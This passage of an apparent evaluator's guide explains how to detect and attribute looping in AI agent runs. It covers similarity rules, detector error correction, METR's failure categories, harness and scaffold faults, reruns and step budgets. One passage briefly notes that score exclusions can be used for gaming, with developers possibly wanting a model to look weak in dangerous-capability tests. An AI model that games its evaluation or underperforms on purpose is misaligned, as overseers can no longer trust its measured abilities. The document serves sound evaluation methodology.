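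The first rule flagged a run if the agent called the same tool with exactly the same arguments in at least three consecutive turns. The second flagged a run if two consecutive pieces of reasoning were more than 75% similar. It used Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts have in common by everything that occurs in either. If it compares words, two texts with 20 different words each are similar enough when they share 18 (18/22 = 82%) but not when they share 17 (17/23 = 74%), so changing three of the 20 words is enough to avoid a flag.

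| | Model E | Model F | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same call three turns running | 28.9% | 12.4% | 16.5 points | 2.3 |
| Reasoning more than 75% similar | 55.3% | 3.6% | 51.7 points | 15.4 |

Model E looped more often than Model F under both rules, but the size of the gap depends almost entirely on the rule. Model E looped a little over twice as often when the rule counted repeated calls, and 15 times as often when it counted repeated reasoning. Reporting only one of these results would give a very different impression from reporting only the other.

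Combining the rules wouldn't settle the question, because the result depends on how much their flags overlap. If both percentages cover the same runs, the share of runs flagged by at least one rule is between 55.3% and 84.2% for Model E and between 12.4% and 16.0% for Model F, so the combined ratio could be anywhere from 3.5 to 6.8. At least 8.8% of Model F's runs contained a repeated call but no flagged reasoning, so the reasoning rule can't just be a more sensitive version of the call rule.

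Writing style and run length may explain some of the gap. A model that introduces every action with the same sentence will trigger the reasoning rule even when its actions differ. Longer runs also give both rules more chances to find a match. In one comparison covering both models, failed runs averaged 133 messages and successful ones 28. If roughly half of these messages came from the agent, and 1% of its turns triggered a rule by accident, the rule would flag 13% of the short runs and 48% of the long ones. Model F gave up in about 40% of its failed runs and Model E in fewer than 10%, so Model E probably had more turns that could trigger a rule. Reporting the share of turns spent in a loop, as well as the share of runs that contain one, would help separate these effects.

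Seah and colleagues' example of repeated reasoning is also ambiguous. In two consecutive turns, the agent wrote that it was giving up because the system didn't respond to its tool calls. The rule correctly found the repetition, but it can't distinguish repetition caused by the model from repetition caused by the test environment.

More looping didn't mean fewer solved tasks. Model E tended to do better overall, and at temperature 1.0 it solved 67.5% of its Intercode attempts, compared with 56.5% for Model F. The number of different tool calls is also a poor measure of whether an agent is trying better ideas. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 on Intercode, that number rose by about 142%, but the model's average score fell by about 39%.

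Seah and colleagues also had a language model scan the Intercode transcripts for repeated actions and for agents stuck on one approach. The model found both much more often on tasks that agents solved in fewer than half of their attempts. The researchers caution that it raised false alarms and missed some cases. The scan is useful for choosing transcripts to read, but not for deciding which of the other two rules is more accurate.

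### Entering a loop and staying in it

A count of runs with loops also doesn't show how many of those runs the agent recovered. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) measures this with a game in which a model has to get from one Wikipedia page to another by following links, in at most 30 steps. At each step, the model sees up to 50 links and a list of the pages it has visited. The shortest route takes three or four links in the 200 easy games, five or six in the 150 medium games, and seven or eight in the 100 hard games.

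Ziomek and colleagues count a game as containing a loop if the model visits any page more than once. They report the share of games with a loop (loop frequency), the share of those games the model still wins (recovery rate), and the highest number of visits to any one page, averaged over games (maximum visits).

Gemini 3 Pro looped in 13% of the 200 easy games, or about 26, and recovered in 62% of those, winning about 16 and losing about 10. It lost 10 easy games in total, so practically all of its losses came in games with a loop. Although 13% of the easy games contained a loop, at most 5% ended in a stuck run. The true share may be lower, because a model can leave a loop and then run out of steps for another reason.

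In one game, Gemini 3 Pro had to get from "Luminogram", a type of photographic image, to "Ionides", a family of art collectors. It reached the page "Parthenon" at steps 9 and 15 and chose "Athens" both times. When it returned to "Parthenon" at step 26, it noticed the loop, chose "Ephesus" instead, and won. In another game, it spent most of steps 8 to 30 going back and forth between "Bawal" and "Rewari", two towns in India, and lost. Loop frequency counts both games the same way. A rule that requires the same choice three turns in a row would miss both loops.

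On the medium games, Kimi K2 and Llama 3.3 70B both looped 73% of the time, but Kimi K2 recovered in 29% of those games and Llama in 17%. Kimi K2 therefore looped and then lost in about 52% of all medium games, compared with 61% for Llama. On the hard games, recovery rates were close to zero for most models. GPT-5 Nano visited its most-visited page 7.1 times per game on average, and Kimi K2 visited its own 6.2 times, which is a lot for a 30-step game.

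These figures can also be checked against each other. Ziomek and colleagues give Claude Opus 4.5's recovery rate on hard games as 1% in one place and 12% in another. The model won 18% of hard games and looped in 92%. Even if it won all of the 8% without a loop, it must have won another 10% after looping, so its recovery rate was at least 11% (10/92), which fits the 12% figure but not the 1%. Evaluators can use the same arithmetic to check whether loop counts match the overall success rate.

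Recovery rates also depend on how a loop is defined. Returning once to a broad page after a dead end can be sensible, so some of the "recoveries" in easy games may have been ordinary backtracking. If a loop required three visits to the same page, loop frequency would fall, and the recovery rate would probably fall too, because the mildest cases would no longer count. Comparing recovery rates between models makes sense only if they use the same definition.

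### Checking a detector against human labels

Lazaridis and colleagues tested their text detector on 81 outputs. The reviewers saw the texts and the definitions, but not the detector's verdicts. They initially agreed on 69 outputs and disagreed on 12 (15%), even though they were judging plain text repetition. A third judgment settled the disagreements.

In the final labels, 44 outputs contained repetition and 37 did not. The detector flagged 36 of the 44, so its sensitivity, the share of real cases it flags, was 82%. It correctly left 32 of the other 37 unflagged, for a specificity of 86%. Of the 41 outputs it flagged, 36 contained repetition, so its precision was 88%.

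Four of the detector's five false alarms came from lines that were empty once it had removed their formatting, so it counted them as a repeated answer. The fifth came from a long row of separator characters. All eight misses involved long blocks of text that repeated with changes or exceeded the limit of 40 tokens. The reviewers counted these blocks as repetition, but the detector's rules don't cover them. An evaluator can fix the empty lines with a small change to the code, but must decide whether the definition should include the long blocks before fixing those. After any change, the evaluator should test the detector on new transcripts, because it will do well on the ones that prompted the change.

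Another detector, Antidoom, raised only one false alarm on the same outputs but missed 18 of the 44 real cases. If people will read every flagged run, the more sensitive detector is usually the better choice, because they can remove its false alarms. Antidoom would be safer for automatically stopping runs. Lazaridis and colleagues also gave the texts to GPT-5.6 Sol, whose labels matched the final human labels on 75 of the 81. This is encouraging for using language models as judges, although a long agent transcript is harder to judge than a repetitive list.

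### Correcting the count for detector errors

When stuck runs are rare, even a good detector can produce more false alarms than real finds. Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 97%, and it flags 5% of runs. The flagged runs include 90% of the stuck ones and 3% of all the others:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

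true rate = (flagged share − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.05 − 0.03) / 0.87 ≈ 2.3%.

Epidemiologists use the same correction when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. In 1,000 runs, the numbers look like this:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 21 | 2 | 23 |
| Not stuck | 29 | 948 | 977 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

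The detector wrongly flags only 3% of the runs that aren't stuck, but there are 977 of those, so it produces about 29 false flags. As a result, only about 41% of the flags are correct (calculated before rounding), and the uncorrected rate of 5% is more than twice the true rate.

The corrected rate depends heavily on the estimate of specificity. When 5% of runs are flagged, a specificity of 97% implies a true rate of 2.3%, while 98% implies 3.4% and 96% implies 1.2%. At 95%, false alarms alone would explain every flag. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 90% to 80% only raises the estimate from 2.3% to 2.6%. Distinguishing a specificity of 97% from 96% would require labels for many hundreds of runs. Reading the 50 flagged runs takes far less work and removes the false alarms directly.

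Reading only the flagged runs can't reveal how many stuck runs the detector missed, so the evaluator should also check a random sample of the unflagged runs. Suppose 21 of the 50 flags are real, and a sample of 100 unflagged runs contains one stuck run. Each sampled run represents 9.5 of the 950 unflagged runs, so the estimated total is 21 + 9.5 = 30.5 stuck runs, or about 3.1%. The detector's estimated sensitivity is 21/30.5, or 69%. Counting the missed run as one instead of 9.5 would give 21/22, or 95%, which is much too high. The same problem affects the 82% sensitivity in the audit by Lazaridis and colleagues, who chose their sample partly by what the detector had found. They warn that their sample can't show how common loops are.

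The detector may have missed stuck runs even if the sample contains none. If two of the 950 unflagged runs are stuck, a random sample of 100 will contain neither of them about 80% of the time. The sample is more likely to expose a poor detector. If the detector had missed 21 stuck runs, the sample would contain at least one about 90% of the time.

For an agent that usually succeeds, reading every failed run is often a more efficient way to find the stuck runs that the detector missed, because a stuck run almost always ends in failure. If 60 of the 1,000 runs failed, the evaluator can read all 60 and hardly needs the detector to count the stuck ones. The main exception is an agent that completes its task and then repeats itself, which a grader that checks only the end state would pass. The successful runs still matter for the recovery rate, because they contain the loops that the agent escaped.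 Among these runs, the evaluator can read the flagged ones and a random sample of the rest, with extra attention to unusually long runs.

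## Deciding whether the model or the test caused the loop

A stuck run is evidence about the model only if the test didn't cause the loop. In 2024, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, published guidelines for making this distinction. They sort failures into three kinds by how easily elicitation would remove them. Elicitation is the work on prompts, tools, settings or training that brings out what a model is able to do. Loops occur in all three kinds.

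| | METR's test | A loop that fits | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | A small fix removes the failure and works on nearly all tasks | The agent keeps choosing the same unhelpful action out of habit | The evaluator fixes the problem and reruns the task, patches the run, or counts it as a success |
| Tradeoff | An easy fix exists for this kind of task but may do harm on others | The agent sticks with an unpromising strategy for too long | The evaluator either treats it as spurious or tries to fix it on practice tasks and then lets remaining failures count |
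| Real | There is no obvious fix | The agent forgets its goal | The failure counts |

One transcript can fit several rows. If a coding agent keeps trying the same two edits while the same twelve tests fail, a reader could call this a bad habit, a strategy held too long, or a lost goal. METR gives three signs of a spurious habit: an attentive person with no knowledge of the subject could spot and correct it, a model such as GPT-4 could learn to recognize it, and it recurs in the same direction.

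Nearly every loop is easy to spot but harder to correct, because telling an agent to stop repeating itself doesn't tell it what to do instead. When Gumaan blocked repeated calls, most of the repeats disappeared but the success rate stayed the same. So a loop should count as spurious only if a simple, general fix makes the agent succeed, not just stop repeating itself.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not tested whether the three kinds are natural groups. Its later practice looks simpler. In a November 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR read many failed runs from an earlier version of the model and found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, at which the model succeeds half the time. When METR excluded the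 seven tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had looked for broken tasks only among the failures. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28%, so the comparison between the two models hardly changed.

Other evaluators now apply fixed rules to each run. *Context2Agent Bench* (2026), a test of customer-support agents built by other AI systems, checks possible causes in a set order, starting with the harness. It regrades and excludes failures that come from sandbox timeouts, grader errors or provider outages. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) use the stop reason, transcript text and usage counters to decide whether the infrastructure caused a run to fail. Their warning signs include exhausted credit, a dead sandbox and a run with no tool calls.

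Both sets of rules aim to remove protocol artefacts, which are failures that the scaffold, harness, task, grader or settings cause and that correcting these would prevent. Fixed rules are consistent, but they can misclassify loops. For example, they can mistake a loop for an artefact when an agent types all its tool calls as ordinary text, as o3-mini did in Vending-Bench, because the harness then counts no tool calls. A loop that keeps starting heavy processes can also cause a sandbox timeout, and the rules then excuse the loop because of the timeout.

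### What a transcript can settle

An evaluator can start with the stop reason, but it depends on the scaffold. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) ran a Qwen model and a MiniMax model in three scaffolds, with 50 runs per combination. In OpenHands-SDK, eight runs of one model and nine of the other hit the turn limit. Only six of each were labeled "turn limit", because runs that also raised an exception were labeled "hang". OpenCode had no turn limit in this setup, so similar runs ended as timeouts or hangs. An evaluator who counted stuck runs by the label "turn limit" would find twelve in OpenHands-SDK and none in OpenCode. It is safer to record the raw events, including every limit the run reached and every exception.

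The part of the transcript just before the first repeat is usually the most useful. There the evaluator can check whether the last new tool call returned an error, whether the harness cut off the output before the line the agent needed, whether every file named in the instructions exists, and whether the agent's commands had any effect. The joint testing exercise by Seah and colleagues has examples of most of these problems.

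In one cybersecurity task, the instructions named a file "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py". Seah and colleagues conclude that this mistake directly caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail, and recommend leaving such results out of the assessment. The mistake is clearly a fault in the test, but it may not fully explain the failures, because the transcript they reproduce includes a directory listing that shows "encrypt.py". The agent later gave up after its attempts to factor a large number timed out. A more careful agent could have opened the right file, although no agent should have to guess what the instructions mean.

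Seah and colleagues also searched for signs of environment faults across the easier set of tasks, using phrases such as "Service unavailable" and "Timeout". They found such signs in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. These rates are a poor measure of how many failures the environment caused, because "Timeout" can also appear when an agent starts a calculation that is far too slow. Both models also faced the same tasks in the same setup, so the threefold gap probably comes partly from the commands they chose. Seah and colleagues note that the affected tasks could still be solved in other ways, but that the faults may have lowered the scores.

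The hardest case to judge is the agent that kept announcing it was giving up. It blamed unresponsive tools and called a tool named "give_up" in two consecutive turns, but the run continued. The published example omits what the harness returned between those turns, so at least three explanations are possible. The tools may have stopped responding. The model may have written the call in a form the harness couldn't execute. Or the call may have been valid in the model's own format, and the code that translated it for the harness may have failed.

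Other details in the exercise are consistent with a formatting problem but don't prove it. One Model F transcript includes a statement that the model had "repeatedly failed to generate a valid tool call". Model F also called a nonexistent tool in 33% of its runs, usually one named "unknown". The model could have generated that name, or the software could have inserted it as a placeholder when it couldn't read a call. Only the model's raw output, before any translation, could show which happened.

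Whether the model or the test caused the loop affects the loop count more than the success rate. If the harness had accepted the first attempt to quit, the run would still have failed, but without this loop.

Comparing runs across tasks can reveal faults that don't show up in a single transcript. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed hard tasks from more than 30 sets and rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken. In four tasks from a set called GAIA2, the software never triggered the events the grader was waiting for, so every run timed out whatever the agent did. An agent that keeps checking for new messages in such a task would appear to be in a loop. Suppose an agent attempts 100 tasks ten times each and gets stuck in 20 of the 1,000 runs. If 18 of those runs are on the same two tasks, the evaluator should inspect those tasks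 first. If the stuck runs are spread over 20 tasks, a task fault is much less likely, but an unreliable server could still be responsible.

### The airline case and the limits of reading

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public example of this kind of review in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They recommend first deciding what the analysis should establish, then confirming that the transcripts contain everything needed, checking the labels against human judgment, and only then relating the labels to success or failure. They applied these steps to data from 13 models on τ-bench Airline, in which an agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer while following a written policy.

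Kirgis and colleagues looked for tasks that fewer than 5% of runs solved, or on which stronger models did relatively badly. Two language models then judged whether each failure was fair, and the researchers checked every task by hand. They found 25 of the 50 tasks were flawed. In nine, the expected answer broke the airline's policy. Eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. Removing all 25 raised the average pass^5 (five successes in five runs) from 20.8% to 40.0%.

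Almost all of that increase comes from removing tasks on which hardly any agent succeeded five times. An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is equivalent to 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% over 25 tasks is equivalent to 10. That leaves 0.4 for the 25 removed tasks, or a pass^5 of 1.6%. Broken tasks would be expected to score this low, but removing any 25 very hard tasks would have raised the average nearly as much, so the new figure is only as reliable as the labels that identify which tasks are broken.

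Careful reviewers disagree about some of these labels. A team at Amazon had earlier flagged 24 of the 50 tasks, including 20 of the 25 that Kirgis and colleagues flagged manually. The two reviews agreed on 41 tasks. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of the 25 on the manual list, so about a third of its flags were wrong by that standard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

The order of a judge's questions can change whether a failed run counts against the agent. Under their instructions, the two judging models first ask whether the agent clearly broke the policy, and then whether it ignored the customer's main request. If either is true, the failure counts against the agent, and the judge never considers whether the task was flawed. *Context2Agent Bench* checks the infrastructure first. A run with both an agent error and a test fault would count as a failure under the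 first procedure but be excluded under the second.

Either order only assigns responsibility and can't establish what would have happened without the fault. Kirgis and colleagues warn against drawing causal conclusions from transcripts without an experiment. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) make the same point more strongly in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*. They argue that labeling a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely occurred alongside it.

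### A fault can be present without explaining the failure

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes a February 2026 experiment that shows how large this difference can be. A Claude model was run on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that agents solve from a command line, under six settings. Only the computing resources changed, while the model, scaffold and tasks stayed the same. In the strictest setting, the harness stopped any container that exceeded the memory and processor allowance specified for its task, even briefly. The most generous setting had no cap.

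| | Strict limit | Three times the specification | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with infrastructure errors | 5.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Success compared with the strict limit | – | No significant change (p = 0.40) | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Between the strict limit and three times the specification, the share of runs with infrastructure errors fell by 3.7 points, but scores differed by just under two points, which is within the noise. Anthropic found that most of the tasks that had been crashing would have failed anyway, because the agent wasn't heading toward a correct solution when it ran out of resources.

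Counting every crashed run as a success, one of METR's options for spurious failures, would have added 5.8 points to the strict score. Rerunning those runs with more generous limits gives a much better estimate of how much the crashes lowered the score. Rerunning is also better than assuming success when a stuck run contains a tool error, because the error may have started the loop or the agent may already have stopped making progress.

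Above three times the specification, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but success rose by almost four. Fewer crashes can account for at most 1.6 of those points. The rest must come from agents using the extra resources for approaches that would otherwise have failed, such as installing large software packages. The extra resources were therefore making the tasks easier as well as repairing the test. For this reason, Anthropic recommends setting a guaranteed allowance and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ only by noise.

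How much extra memory raises the score depends on the tasks. On 227 SWE-bench problems with ten runs each, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

### Changing one thing at a time

To find out what caused a loop, the evaluator has to rerun the agent with only one part of the setup changed.

| What changes | Result that points to the model | Result that points to the test |
|---|---|---|
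| Temperature | Loops occur throughout the range the developer recommends | Loops occur only outside that range |
| Scaffold | Loops occur in several scaffolds that work well for other models | Loops disappear in another scaffold with equivalent tools and limits |
| Tool feedback | The agent repeats a call after a clear and accurate error message | The agent stops repeating once a missing or wrong message is corrected |
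| Memory | The agent repeats a call while the record of it is in view | The agent stops once the scaffold keeps a record it used to delete |
| Inference provider | Loops are about equally common with every provider of the same model | Loops occur with only one provider |
| Restart before the loop | The agent loops as often after the evaluator repairs the suspected fault | The agent loops in unrepaired copies but rarely in repaired ones |

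When an agent usually succeeds, a successful rerun is weak evidence that a new setting fixed the loop. If the agent gets stuck in 2% of runs, 20 reruns with the new setting will all avoid getting stuck about two times in three, even if the setting changes nothing. The evaluator therefore also needs to rerun the original setting, at the same time and equally often. Starting the reruns from a point just before the loop helps, because loops are usually much more common there.

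**Temperature.** A higher temperature can reduce loops while hiding a weakness, so the evaluator should also compare success and token use. Other settings affect randomness too. In the joint exercise, Model F could choose only among its 64 most likely tokens, and only among those that together made up 95% of the probability, while Model E had neither restriction. Model E's success fell at high temperatures, but Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest that the other settings may explain this difference, in which case the same temperature did not affect both models' sampling equally.

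The developer's own scaffold isn't always the best one for a test. When METR ran GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model's estimated time horizon was under an hour, far below the result in METR's own scaffold, though the two sets of tasks weren't identical. Switching scaffolds also changes several things at once, including prompts, tools and memory. If the loops disappear, the evaluator still has to find out which changes mattered, for example by reverting them one at a time.

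A faulty scaffold can also make an agent waste effort without making it fail much more often. Seah and colleagues removed the Python tool while the prompt still said it was available. The agents sometimes kept calling the missing tool, but they also found workarounds, such as running Python from the command line. Success fell only slightly, while Model E's token use on the easier tasks rose 13-fold.

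To test whether tool feedback caused a loop, the evaluator should replace the missing or misleading message with an accurate one, because other changes can affect loops for unrelated reasons. In Zenkri and Brock's lockbox experiment, false reports made GPT-4o loop less, but that doesn't mean the accurate reports were at fault. For the agent that kept giving up, a good test would be to send a message that the harness received no valid tool call, with an example of the correct format. If the agent then quit properly, the lack of that message would explain the repetition.

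**Memory.** Chen and colleagues tested the effect of memory directly. When they removed the record of a completed call, Qwen3-8B repeated the call far more often. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) uses a similar method. It keeps all earlier steps fixed, edits only what the model sees at one decision, and compares samples from the original and edited versions.

Deleting repeated calls from the history also shortens it, which could help by itself. The controls that Pakhomov and Nijkamp list include neutral text of the same length. If the loop stops whether the evaluator deletes the repeats or replaces them with neutral text, the repeated text probably triggered it. If the loop stops only after deletion, length is the more likely cause. Even a clear result may not show whether the model or the test is responsible. METR's guidelines list a summary that omits important information as a tradeoff,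 because a scaffold that keeps everything can run out of context.

**Inference provider.** Companies that serve the same open model can use different numerical precision, conversation templates, or code for reading tool calls, and these differences may not be visible in the transcript. A developer's own service can also have faults. Eight days after getting access to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR learned that a bug might have affected the version it was testing, and it had to collect its results again. Anthropic has noticed that success rates vary with the time of day, probably because response times do, but it hasn't measured the effect. Alternating between providers over the same days keeps such changes from being mistaken for differences between the providers.

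**Restart.** In the previous restart experiment, the evaluator replaced the first repeated action to find out whether the loop caused the failure. To find out whether the test caused the loop, the evaluator leaves the agent alone and repairs the suspected fault in the test in half of the copies. The other copies must stay unrepaired for comparison. In Canale and Soulis's *ReplayRCA* (2026), a model proposes one replacement action to rescue a failed run. Its score is the success rate after the replacement minus the success rate when the original action is replayed, with five continuations of each. The subtraction removes successes that the agent would have achieved on a second try anyway.

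Those second-try successes matter even more when the failure is rare. If 30 of 40 repaired copies succeed but 24 of 40 unrepaired copies do too, the result is weak evidence of a test fault. The repair accounts for at most 15 percentage points, and a difference of that size could easily be chance with so few copies. Canale and Soulis avoided this problem by keeping only failures that recurred in at least 80% of unaltered replays. They also excluded runs that had used up their steps. An evaluator can use their design to study occasional loops but can't assume their results apply.

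A restarted copy may also differ from the original run. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) replayed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a simulated collection of everyday apps. With the documented settings, 42 runs reproduced the original printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the random-number generator before every step, 68 did. Most of this 26-run gap came from harmless details such as the expiry times of login tokens. The gap shrank to 4 runs when they compared only the databases and test results.

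Comparing restored copies with each other doesn't reliably reveal differences from the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored copies from 24 saved states in an environment where tools sometimes failed at random. With fixed random seeds, copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the position in the sequence of random numbers, so different calls failed after the restart. Saving that position removed every difference.

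If a random tool failure started the loop, the restored copies may not contain that failure, and the evaluator may wrongly conclude that the loop went away by itself. To catch this, the evaluator can replay the original actions in one unaltered copy and compare the results with the original transcript.

### When only one model loops in only one scaffold

Some loops belong to a combination of model and scaffold. Suppose an evaluator runs two models in two scaffolds, 200 times each:

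| | Scaffold 1 | Scaffold 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 stuck runs (8%) | 2 stuck runs (1%) |
| Model B | 2 stuck runs (1%) | 2 stuck runs (1%) |

Someone who compares the models only in Scaffold 1 will blame Model A, but someone who tries Model A in both scaffolds will blame Scaffold 1. The effect of the scaffold depends on the model, which statisticians call an interaction. Changing scaffolds lowers Model A's rate by seven percentage points and leaves Model B's unchanged, so the interaction is seven points.

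Interactions in real tests can be much larger. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 39 tasks that involve reproducing the results of scientific papers from their code.

| | CORE-Agent scaffold | OpenCode scaffold | Developer's own scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 82.1% | 92.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3% | 84.6% | 94.9% |

GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks in CORE-Agent but only two in OpenAI's own scaffold, so it solved at least 17 of those 19 tasks when the scaffold changed. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task in CORE-Agent, which shows that the scaffold isn't simply broken. (Reasoning settings also differed between some of these runs, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap.)

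Nadgir and colleagues traced 14 of 56 failures to agents that ran out of time while repeatedly trying fixes that didn't work. Eight of the 14 occurred with the OpenCode scaffold and three with CORE-Agent. Each scaffold had 117 runs across the same three models, so these failures occurred in about 7% and 3% of runs, and the difference could be due to chance.

Averaged over many tests, the model affects results more than the scaffold does. Shi and colleagues compared eight models on 54 sets of tasks and found that the estimated effects of the models had a range about five times as wide as those of the scaffolds. But an average can hide how a particular model and scaffold interact, because a scaffold that helps one model as much as it hurts another has an average effect of zero.

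The main argument for counting such a loop against the model is that other models cope with the same conditions. In one Terminal-Bench task, some models start by installing a large collection of data-science packages, which uses up the available memory before they have written any of the solution. Others write the calculation using only Python's standard library and succeed. Real users also work with imperfect tools, so a model that gets stuck when something is slightly unusual is less useful to them. If evaluators excuse every failure that a different scaffold would have prevented, they test each model only under the conditions that suit it best.

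However, the models that cope may do so only because someone developed the scaffold with them in mind. Tool names, message formats and reminders that work well for one model can work poorly for another. If a one-line change to the format of a tool call stops the loop without causing problems elsewhere, the loop is weak evidence of a limit on the model's capabilities. METR's guidelines would classify such a loop as spurious and also direct evaluators to use the best-performing scaffold they have.

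The relevant rate depends on the claim. For a company about to deploy Model A in Scaffold 1, it is 8%, whatever caused the loops. For a claim about what Model A can do at its best, the 1% rate is more relevant. An evaluator who wants to call the loops a general weakness of Model A needs to find them in at least one more scaffold that nobody tuned for a competing model. Until then, the evaluator can say only that Model A gets stuck in loops in Scaffold 1.

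### Setting the rules before seeing the score

The evaluator can put these criteria in a decision table and finalize it before looking at how any exclusion would change the result. Each loop gets the label in the first row that fits it.

| Evidence | Label | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| No agent could pass the task as written, for example because the answer key is wrong | Task fault | Repairs the task and reruns it for every model, or drops it for every model |
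| A fault came before the first repeat, and repairing it clearly reduces the loops compared with unrepaired copies | Protocol artefact | Repairs the fault and reruns every run it affected, including the successes |
| The loop is much more common in one combination of model and scaffold than either would predict | Interaction | Keeps the run in the score for that combination and names both parts |
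| The loop recurs across reasonable settings, or repairing the suspected fault makes no clear difference despite enough copies to detect one | Model failure | Keeps the run |
| The transcript is incomplete, or the reruns are inconclusive | Undecided | Keeps the run in the main score and also gives the score without it |

The score is biased unless the evaluator also reruns the successes that the fault affected. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 runs and gets stuck in 10. The evaluator reads the stuck runs and finds that the harness cut off an important tool result in six of them. Dropping these six raises the success rate to 90/94, or 95.7%. But the harness also cut off results in 40 of the successful runs, which nobody read. Dropping all 46 affected runs gives 50/54, or 92.6%. If the evaluator instead fixes the harness and reruns all 46, and 44 succeed, the success rate is 94%, which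 is the only one of the three figures that estimates how the agent does when the harness works properly.

METR's guidelines forbid using discretion about exclusions to lower the total score, and treat a much lower score after exclusions as evidence of gaming. This rule makes sense in tests for dangerous abilities, where a developer may want the model to look weak. A company that wants to show its agent is reliable has the opposite incentive, so its rules need to guard against exclusions that raise the score. In both cases, it helps to write the rules in advance and publish a list of every excluded run with the reason. METR also suggests a summary of each failed run, so an outside reviewer can check the classification.

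Two people should then label the runs independently. Someone else first removes the model's name from each transcript and cuts it shortly after the first few repeats, so that the labelers can't see whether the agent recovered. The set should include runs with similar faults that succeeded. The blinding won't be perfect, since models often have a recognizable style. It also helps to ask the labelers factual questions, such as whether a tool returned an error before the first repeat, and then use the table to convert their answers into a label. Sediqin and colleagues also separate these steps, using language models to label the evidence and fixed rules to produce the verdict.

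The labelers will still disagree sometimes. Suppose they read 40 stuck runs. Both blame the test in 10 and neither does in 24. In the remaining six they disagree, with each of them blaming the test in three. They agree on 85% of the runs, but two people who each blamed the test in 13 of 40 runs at random would agree on 56%. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (0.85 − 0.56) / (1 − 0.56) ≈ 0.66

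A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Shi and colleagues also got 0.66 when two experienced people labeled 200 transcripts for twelve kinds of failure, so six disputes in 40 runs would be fairly normal. A third labeler can settle disputes caused by a misreading. If the labelers disagree because evidence is missing, a majority vote can't supply that evidence, and the run should stay undecided until a rerun gives an answer.

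## Budgets, cut-off runs and restarts

When the harness stops a run at its limit, the agent may have been looping or only slow, and nobody knows how the run would have ended. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) shows this with three attempts by Qwen3-8B, each limited to 4,096 tokens, to find the smallest odd prime that divides 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. One attempt found the answer after 1,478 tokens, and another made an arithmetic error and gave a wrong answer after 3,032. The third was testing small primes one at a time and had reached 43 when its tokens ran out, so it might well have found 97 with a higher limit.

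If a run reaches its budget limit and the transcript shows no loop, the run is unfinished. If the agent was still looping at the limit, the run counts as stuck, but only at that budget, because the agent might have recovered with a larger one. The Gemini 2.0 Flash agent in Vending-Bench did nothing useful for hundreds of messages and then recovered.

The evaluator should still grade every cut-off run, because some agents finish the task and then keep working. In *DeployBench* (2026), which tests agents on deploying research artifacts, 65 runs by five models hit the time limit, but 13 of those runs had succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex had succeeded in 7 of its 16 timed-out runs, and counting those timeouts as failures would have lowered its success rate from 51% to 37%.

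Dropping the cut-off runs is no better, because with a very small budget only the easy tasks finish, and an agent can score close to 100% on the runs that remain. Reporting each outcome separately is safer, as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) does with successes, failed submissions, time limits and step limits.

### Choosing a budget from the success curve

To choose a budget, the evaluator can give some practice runs a generous limit and record the step at which each success arrives. This shows how many runs would have succeeded under any smaller limit. Here is an invented example with 200 runs:

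| Limit in steps | 50 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 150 | 176 | 186 | 189 | 189 |
| Success rate | 75% | 88% | 93% | 94.5% | 94.5% |

A limit of 400 steps looks reasonable here. With a limit of 200, 14 runs would lack a success, and three of them were only slow. The extra 200 steps let the 11 runs that never succeed use up to 2,200 more steps between them, or more than 700 for each additional success. That may still be worthwhile in a study of rare loops, where having three slow runs among 14 suspected loops matters. If the aim is to predict how a product will behave, however, the right limit is the product's own, even if the curve is still rising there.

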